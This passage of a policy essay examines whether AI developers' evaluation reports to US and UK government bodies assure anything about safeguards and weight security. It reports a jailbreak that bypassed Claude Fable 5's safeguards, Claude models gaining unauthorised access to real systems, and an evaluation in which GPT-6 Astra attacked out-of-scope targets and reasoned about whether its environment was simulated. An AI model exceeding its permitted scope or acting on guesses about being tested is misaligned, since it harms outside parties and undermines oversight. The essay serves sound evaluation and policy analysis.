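# Reporting AI Safety Evaluations to Governments as External Assurance of Developers' Safeguards and Security

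## What reporting to government is supposed to assure

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Several large developers voluntarily share the results with government bodies, or give officials access to the model before release so they can run their own tests. This gives officials an early look at what new models can do. Developers also use it as a credential. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a page on how the company manages risk, names two government institutes among the outside organisations that have tested its models. Whether this should reassure outsiders depends on what they want to be assured of.

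Three government bodies matter most here. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) under voluntary agreements. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government, also under voluntary arrangements. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, has the lead in developing a classified test of models' cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

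Suppose a developer tells CAISI that its newest model can find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A hospital administrator reads about this, notes that the government has looked at the model, and concludes that the developer must be secure. But the developer reported only what the model can do, which is no evidence that the company is secure. Arguably it is a reason for more concern, since a model with that skill is more worth stealing.

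### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The administrator's inference runs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is about what the model can do, and the evidence for it comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. DualChem is broadly this kind of evaluation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help agencies determine a model's risk in chemistry. Refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do, so developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains.

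The claim that safeguards work needs a separate test, because testing a model without its safeguards doesn't show how well they hold. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a deployed model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Government bodies also test safeguards. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving both institutions successive versions of its classifiers, which are filters that look for attempts to get around the model's restrictions. The two kinds of test produce separate results, and a reader who hears only that "the government tested the model" cannot tell which kind took place.

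Reporting is also supposed to assure developer security, which is the protection of a company's model weights, code and internal systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters or account monitoring. The claim about safeguards therefore holds only for people who use the model through channels the developer controls. How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, so the research organisation RAND grades security from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states.

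Finally, containment means keeping the developer's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) inside the systems they have permission to use. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Protecting model weights from theft does not prevent such incidents, because they start inside the company.

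Ordinary usage adds to the confusion because "security" can mean several of these things at once. Anthropic writes that government feedback improves its "security measures", but the rest of the sentence is about withstanding misuse, which is a matter of safeguards. The AI Security Institute says its experts find vulnerabilities in AI systems and strengthen their safeguards, partly to help developers with "the security of their systems". Neither use is wrong, but a reader who takes "security" to mean protection against theft will misunderstand both.

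*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, also treats misuse, unintended system behaviour and information security as distinct categories of risk. It uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation from one part of a system examined in isolation. Existing practice makes this mistake easy to make. The paper's survey of outside assessments up to December 2025 found that most of the effort went into what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, while assessments of protective measures and of the companies themselves were comparatively rare.

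### What assurance means

Accountants have long had to work out what lets a stranger rely on one party's statement, and their answer is general enough to use here. It is set out in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 Revised*. The standard applies to matters other than past financial accounts, and it remains in use for subjects other than sustainability, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).

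*ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, as printed by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner examines something that a responsible party (here, the developer) answers for. The practitioner measures it against criteria, or benchmarks, or checks a measurement that someone else has made. The practitioner must gather enough evidence of appropriate quality, then write a conclusion intended to raise the confidence of intended users. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the English and Welsh chartered accountants' body, specifies that at least one of those users must be someone other than the responsible party.

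A practitioner can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. Misstatements in ISAE 3000 include omissions, so a developer's account could fail even if every sentence in it is true.

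Disclosure, testing and certification each fall short of assurance or differ from it. Disclosure is the developer's own account, published or handed over, and nobody need have checked it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone can ever be enough for frontier AI, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that assess themselves. Testing produces evidence. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer by Carnahan and Phelps (2018), states that a test can serve as a basis for an attestation, a statement that the object has met the requirements, but does not include one. Certification does include an attestation. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* defines it as a third party's attestation that a product, process or person has met specified requirements,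 so somebody must first have specified them. An assurance conclusion can take more forms, including a qualified opinion or a refusal to give an opinion.

Reporting to government includes some parts of the full assurance process. A developer that sends CAISI its own results provides the material an assurance practitioner would check, and CAISI does the measuring when it runs tests itself. It is doubtful whether reporting includes the final steps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed with NIST made no provision for public transparency about testing.

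The government bodies' stated aims are narrower than assurance. NIST says that its agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do. The AI Security Institute says its purpose is to inform governments about risk and help leading developers. An accountant would probably classify the help to developers as consulting, which ISAE 3000 expressly excludes from assurance. The work may well give officials justified confidence in a particular safeguard, or justified alarm, but the hospital administrator gains neither unless somebody passes on a conclusion and the grounds for it.

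### Four tests

The definition yields four questions to put to any piece of reporting:

1. Does the evidence bear on the claim?
2. Did the checker have enough access?
3. Is the checker independent and competent?
4. Is there a conclusion that others can rely on?

Carnahan and Phelps illustrate relevance with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element cannot give a buyer confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. The software-flaw example has the same problem to a greater degree, since the cord is at least part of the pot's electrical safety. A capability result can establish that safeguards and security matter a great deal for a given model, but not that they are adequate.

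Under the accounting rules in ISAE 3000, a practitioner may take on the work only with a reasonable prospect of getting the evidence, and must ordinarily decline if the client's restrictions would leave no basis for a conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must examine the design of relevant controls and confirm, not only by asking staff, that the company has put them in place. A practitioner who intends to rely on a control must also test whether it works in operation.

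The access a developer gives governments may let them test some of its claims thoroughly but not others. Anthropic says that it gave government testers versions of its models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on the safeguards' architecture and live scores from its classifiers. This gives testers a lot of evidence about whether the filters can be bypassed, but it would not show them which employees can copy the weights. Because the arrangements are voluntary, a developer can also give less access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a case in which UK AISI lost its chance to examine the safeguards while they could still change before launch.

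A checker needs both independence and competence to be of much use. The lead practitioner under ISAE 3000 needs skill in assurance work and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. A brilliant hacker might have the subject knowledge but not the assurance skill. The usual worry about independence is money, but Brundage and colleagues also ask for freedom from political influence. That matters for a body inside a government that also wants to use and promote the technology. Executive Order 14409 aims both to accelerate AI innovation and to improve security, and a companion memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. In StandardsPortal's terms, a buyer who checks a supplier's goods is a second party, and certification requires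 a third. The US government both tests these models and is a prospective customer for them. Its lines of command also matter. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The last question is whether others can rely on the conclusion. However good the testing is, they need to see the criteria and a written result. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* contrasts AI testing with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, share the data with the public and set national standards. A car buyer can look up how a model did and what the test involved. In August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished the federal AI testing framework, but it released neither the text nor the metrics, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes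 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Whether results would be published was also in doubt, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This secrecy may be sensible, because a detailed account of how to make a model dangerous is itself dangerous. A trusted checker could still publish the conclusion and its scope while withholding the rest.

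### Why a government might be the right checker

Governments know things about attackers that no private evaluator can know, such as which states are trying to break into AI companies, what tools they use, and how much effort they will spend. NIST's agreements allow for testing in classified environments by evaluators from across government. Anthropic credits its government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how). The company has an interest in praising them, but it also lists specific weaknesses that they found in its classifiers.

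Nuclear weapons are perhaps the clearest case. Much of the information needed to tell a dangerous question from a physics student's homework is secret, so a developer can hardly build a good filter alone. Anthropic developed one with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the filter is already running on Claude traffic and early data suggest that it works well, though this is Anthropic's interpretation of its own data.

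A government institute also sells no competing model and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines. Brundage and colleagues observe that private evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. They still want private firms to do most of the auditing, under public oversight, because governments find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists and to move at the industry's speed. These difficulties limit governments' capacity to audit but don't reduce their advantage in secret knowledge.

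That advantage would matter most in judging whether a developer's security could stop a hostile intelligence service from stealing the model weights. But the work NIST and Anthropic describe is mostly testing models and the filters around them.

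## How developers report evaluation results to government bodies

From October 2023 until January 2025, the US government required the largest AI developers to report how they protected their model weights. The federal arrangements that replaced this requirement are voluntary and deal mainly with what models can do.

### A legal duty between two sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights against intruders and disloyal staff. The commitments did not specify which government office would receive the information or when.

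President Biden made part of this mandatory with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The requirement applied to companies building models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, initially 10^26. These companies had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm, and the measures they had taken in response. They also had to report how they protected their training runs physically and digitally, who held the model weights, and how they kept those weights safe.

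The required reports therefore covered security as well as capabilities. They were still only the developers' own accounts, because the order set no standard for the protections and no procedure for outsiders to inspect them. But officials could legally require companies to report on their protections, and could compare the reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (the date given by the Congressional Research Service).

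In May 2024, while the duty was in force, sixteen companies promised at the AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and what they would do about them. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details they could not publish. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

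### The CAISI agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to their major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says the parties to the earlier agreements have renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions and seldom create legally enforceable obligations.

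Coverage is wide but incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted every major US frontier developer as a participant after the May announcement, but Meta was not on the list. Hale's (2026) *We hope to sign the agreement soon* reported that seven weeks later the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models. CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to grant it that standing, but none had passed, so the agreements depended on the continued goodwill of the companies and the administration.

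### What happens in an evaluation

The developer normally starts the process. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government, and its agreements let it examine models before release. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit every model, so the developer has to decide which ones are worth submitting. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises early access for models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". Anthropic would presumably be the first to judge whether a model fits that description.

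A developer can share its own test results with a government body, give it access to the model, or do both. Results are easier to provide than model access but harder to check, because a reader cannot easily tell how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities, and a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. METR found that seven of the twelve published frameworks included an intention to test in a way that would not underestimate the model. Officials with access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced, can try to bring out its abilities themselves. Anthropic has also promised early access to its models' safeguards, staff to work beside the government's evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

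CAISI's evaluators do some of the testing. Specialists from elsewhere in government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. In a classified environment, evaluators can use questions and threat information that they could not send to a company's ordinary offices.

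Government testers also need test material that developers have not seen. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, has 600 questions written by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn widely circulated ones, which inflates their scores. Scale has therefore withheld the questions. A developer's score on a public benchmark may be inflated even if the developer reports it honestly.

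The findings go back to the developer, who may then change the model or its filters and submit them again. CAISI ran a second round like this in June 2026, testing both the old and new safeguards on an Anthropic model. Anthropic now promises to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so officials can test them independently.

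Much less reaches the public. The US and UK institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 the following month. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Axios mentions only one published evaluation, which concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer outside these agreements. The public often hears about a government test only from the company whose model was tested. For example, Anthropic reported in its own announcement that CAISI's researchers consider the June safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may well have reported their view accurately, but the announcement does not show what they tested or what reservations they had.

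Under the voluntary agreements, developers are not required to make improvements after a bad result, and officials have no power to block a release. The developer can fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. Officials can still apply pressure. OpenAI delayed the wider rollout of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. Such a request may be hard to refuse, but it depends on the officials' influence.

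### The classified route under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds another route for reporting, run largely by security agencies. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

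The benchmarking process consists of secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them. The NSA also has its own uses for cyber capabilities, which raises a question about its independence.

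Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still be within the terms of the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Officials might therefore have more than 30 days before general release, but other organisations would be using the model for part of that time. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and that coverage may have gaps if major developers don't take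 part or the government defines covered models narrowly.

Under another clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the NSA finds, without breaching the section. Ropes & Gray nonetheless expects such voluntary terms to become binding in practice, because companies that stay out may face informal pressure and reputational damage. The White House's public appeal to Meta, three weeks after the order, looks like an early example of such pressure.

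The Congressional Research Service reads the order as part of a shift in federal policy towards security concerns, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The reporting provisions reflect little of that shift. The benchmark covers the model's cyber capabilities, not the developer's defences. Section 3 mentions cybersecurity and insider risk, but as conditions on the government's access, apparently to protect what the developer hands over. That protection matters because federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models would be an attractive target.

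The order's companion memorandum, which the president signed on 5 June, addresses developers' own security and directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Such work might improve security considerably, but it would differ from the old duty, which required every developer above the threshold to describe its protections to the government.

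US agencies finished the White House's framework for testing AI models by their deadline, and talks on the next steps had begun, an official said (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, more than five weeks after announcing that it was complete (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

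Even the list of participating companies is uncertain. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Someone at a bank or hospital who wants to know whether a model has been through the process may have to rely on the developer's word.

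### Reporting to the UK institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is not a regulator, and developers remain responsible for releasing their models. Developers agree to give it early access to their models. Its staff run their own tests and report the findings to the developer, who can act on them before launch.

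The US and UK governments can both test the same model. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic does not break the hours down by tester, so the total does not show how much of the testing was independent.

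UK AISI depends on the cooperation of mostly American companies, which can withhold it. For example, eWeek reported that Anthropic decided to keep a model from British pre-release testing. The US government could also block access. When it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This would presumably have excluded British evaluators even if Anthropic had wanted them to continue.

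### Promises in developers' own frameworks

Some developers also promise in their published frameworks to notify a government when certain events occur. These events vary a good deal, and they determine what the government learns.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the edition METR listed in December 2025, committed the company to notify a US government body if a model needed "stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard", the company's baseline set of safeguards and security measures. Officials would therefore learn that a model had become more dangerous even if Anthropic believed it had the danger under control.

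Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a higher threshold for reporting. The company aims, but does not firmly commit, to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A company that trusts its own safeguards could conclude that the risk is mitigated and that it has nothing to report, although the adequacy of those safeguards is what an outsider would most like to check.

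Anthropic's June 2026 promise applies to "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", so it covers safeguard failures, which the version 2.2 clause did not mention. As worded, none of these three promises would require a company to tell the government that someone had broken into its network or copied its weights.

METR found commitments on protecting model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, so the companies recognise the problem. But these commitments are mostly promises, which give a government no evidence of whether the companies have kept them. All twelve frameworks also contain some form of accountability. Six companies have since agreed under a separate White House Accord to hire external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

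### The June 2026 suspension

Ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, his administration forced a developer to take two models off the market. The trigger was a finding that researchers at another company made after the models were on sale. On the available evidence, no result the developer had reported to the government led to the removal.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

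Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, to the finding, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Amazon was well informed but hardly disinterested. It is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, and it also develops its own frontier models, for which it has published a safety framework.

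On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain the order's reach. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

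Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic's account of the cause is therefore partly inference, though it later stated that the directive came after the government had learned of Amazon's report. In both Anthropic's account and the *Journal*'s, the concern was a bypass of the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's July description refers only to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", which could suggest that a capability test prompted the suspension.

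Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, saying that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it first reviewed were minor and already known. It also reports that in later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake. The government has not published a competing analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials disagreed with the technical facts or judged the same facts more strictly.

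Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls were lifted 18 days after the withdrawal.

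Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier. By Anthropic's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI, the body with the most experience of examining Anthropic's models, tested the old and new safeguards during this period and so helped resolve the dispute. Whether anyone consulted CAISI before the order went out is not public.

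The episode shows that the US government can act on a bad result, but only by using powers outside the reporting arrangements. Developers cannot easily predict when it will use them. According to Anthropic, neither companies nor governments have an agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The company is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on at least the first criterion.

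Until officials adopt such a standard, a developer that reports a bad result has reason to worry about how they will respond. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has warned that he may reimpose the controls if Anthropic does not honour its commitments, according to Republic World. The warning gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its promises of early access and notification, but it could also make companies more cautious about volunteering results that officials might treat as grounds for another suspension.

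## What a dangerous-capability result says about safeguards

Government testers often work with models whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed. Their results therefore show how dangerous a model would be without protection, which helps determine how much protection it needs but not whether the developer has provided it.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

A model that refuses a question scores no better than one that doesn't know the answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its flagship model of September 2026, reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, much of which specialists never write down. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above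 the expert baseline.

The adjusted score is an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Applied to OpenAI's figures, that method would give about 86%, still above the baseline.

Such corrections work for lists of questions but help less in a task with many steps, such as breaking into a network, where one refusal near the start can end the attempt before the tester sees whether the model could do the rest. Testers therefore prefer to remove the safeguards. OpenAI runs some of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. For cyber tests, UK AISI has turned off the classifiers that block hacking. OpenAI says the institute did this "to measure underlying capability" in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol,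 Astra's predecessor. Neither Sol nor the Anthropic model in the same test was on sale in the configuration the institute used, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

An attacker who bypasses the filters or steals the weights gets the unprotected model, so officials planning for the worst case need to know what that model can do.

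UK AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

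The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. The centre still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, which seems right because they can't count on a developer's filters to stop every attacker.

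UK AISI lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between this test and a real attack. But Zero Energy could not measure how strong OpenAI's safeguards are, because the institute ran the test without them.

### How much a high result should change a reader's mind

How effective safeguards need to be depends on how capable the model is. Suppose that an unprotected model would lead to 100 serious attacks a year, and that a government will tolerate one. The safeguards then have to stop 99% of the attacks. If a more capable successor would lead to 1,000 attacks a year, its safeguards have to stop 99.9%. A filter that still stops 99% would let through ten attacks a year, which is more than the government will tolerate.

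Nobody can use a dangerous-capability result to count future attacks. A high result still raises the standard that safeguards must meet, but it provides no information about how well they work.

A likelihood ratio makes the second half of that claim precise. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. After seeing the evidence, a reader should multiply their existing odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds.

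Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a developer's safeguards stop nearly all attempts at misuse, which is odds of 1 to 1. A government body then tests the model with the safeguards off and reports high capability. If the probability of that result is 90% when the safeguards are good, it is also 90% when they are bad, because safeguards that are off can't affect the score. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the reader remains 50% confident.

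The calculation is different for a direct test of safeguards, such as the joint red-teaming of biological protections in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If skilled testers would fail to get past good safeguards 60% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, failure is three times as likely when the safeguards are good. Seeing the testers fail would then raise a reader's confidence in the safeguards from 50% to 75%.

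In practice the ratio for a capability report may not be exactly 1, because the developers of the most capable models tend to have the most money and staff, and presumably devote some of both to safeguards. But the link between capability and safeguards seems weak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that protections varied widely and that testers could bypass them in every system they had examined, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

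A high result can also oblige a developer to act, which is a better reason to doubt that the ratio is 1. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, and says it significantly strengthened its protections as a result. The rating could reasonably make a reader who trusts OpenAI to follow those rules more confident in the safeguards. However, that extra confidence comes from the company's record of following its rules, which the capability test doesn't add to. The rating also means the safeguards have more to protect against, so the reader might be less confident that they are adequate, even while believing they are stronger.

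### UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs. The evaluation was much narrower than that figure alone suggests, and it does not show that OpenAI was selling a model that hacks strangers nearly a third of the time.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Astra would attack outsiders when it had permission to attack only a named target. The study focused on supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker puts harmful code into software that the real target depends on. Astra was given very difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises, most of which began with notes recording that earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident.

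Other AI models simulated every computer, website and person that Astra encountered, so no real system was at risk. The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times with Astra's cyber classifiers turned off.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs got as far as the final stage of an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5's was zero. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set of scenarios. Souly and colleagues describe the final stage as an attempt to deliver harmful code to an outsider's project. The simulated owner of the project sometimes blocked the attempt, so Astra's figure may include failed attacks. But some runs ended at an earlier stage because the budget ran out, and longer runs might have produced more attacks.

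In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, adding a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With the original wording, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

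The evaluation measures what Astra tends to do more than what it can do. It is good evidence that Astra, without its classifiers, often exceeds the limits of its task under these conditions, and does so more often than its predecessors. It is weaker evidence that the attacks would succeed, since an AI model playing the software owner may be easier to fool than a real owner.

It is also uncertain how far the behaviour would carry over to real systems. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, sometimes as a justification for attacking. The finding would matter much less outside the laboratory if Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its grounds for suspicion were false. In one run it counted 63 characters in a 64-character string and concluded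 that the string was artificial. Souly and colleagues add that attacking an out-of-scope target is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the target is real.

These results don't give a rate for the product OpenAI sells, which has its classifiers on. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. If they caught half of the attempts, the 29.2% would fall to about 15%, and if they caught 99%, to about 0.3%. The evaluation gives no basis for choosing between these figures. Both apply only to scenarios as difficult as the institute's, which ordinary customers presumably seldom create.

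OpenAI says it also monitors the released model whenever it uses tools, for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. A run without the company's safeguards can't show how much that monitoring would catch. The evaluation also didn't involve a malicious user, so it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a person who asked Astra to attack someone. The evaluation gives a bank or hospital considering the product good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence about its classifiers and monitoring, and to keep the model away from systems it doesn't need to reach.

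### When a low result supports modest safeguards

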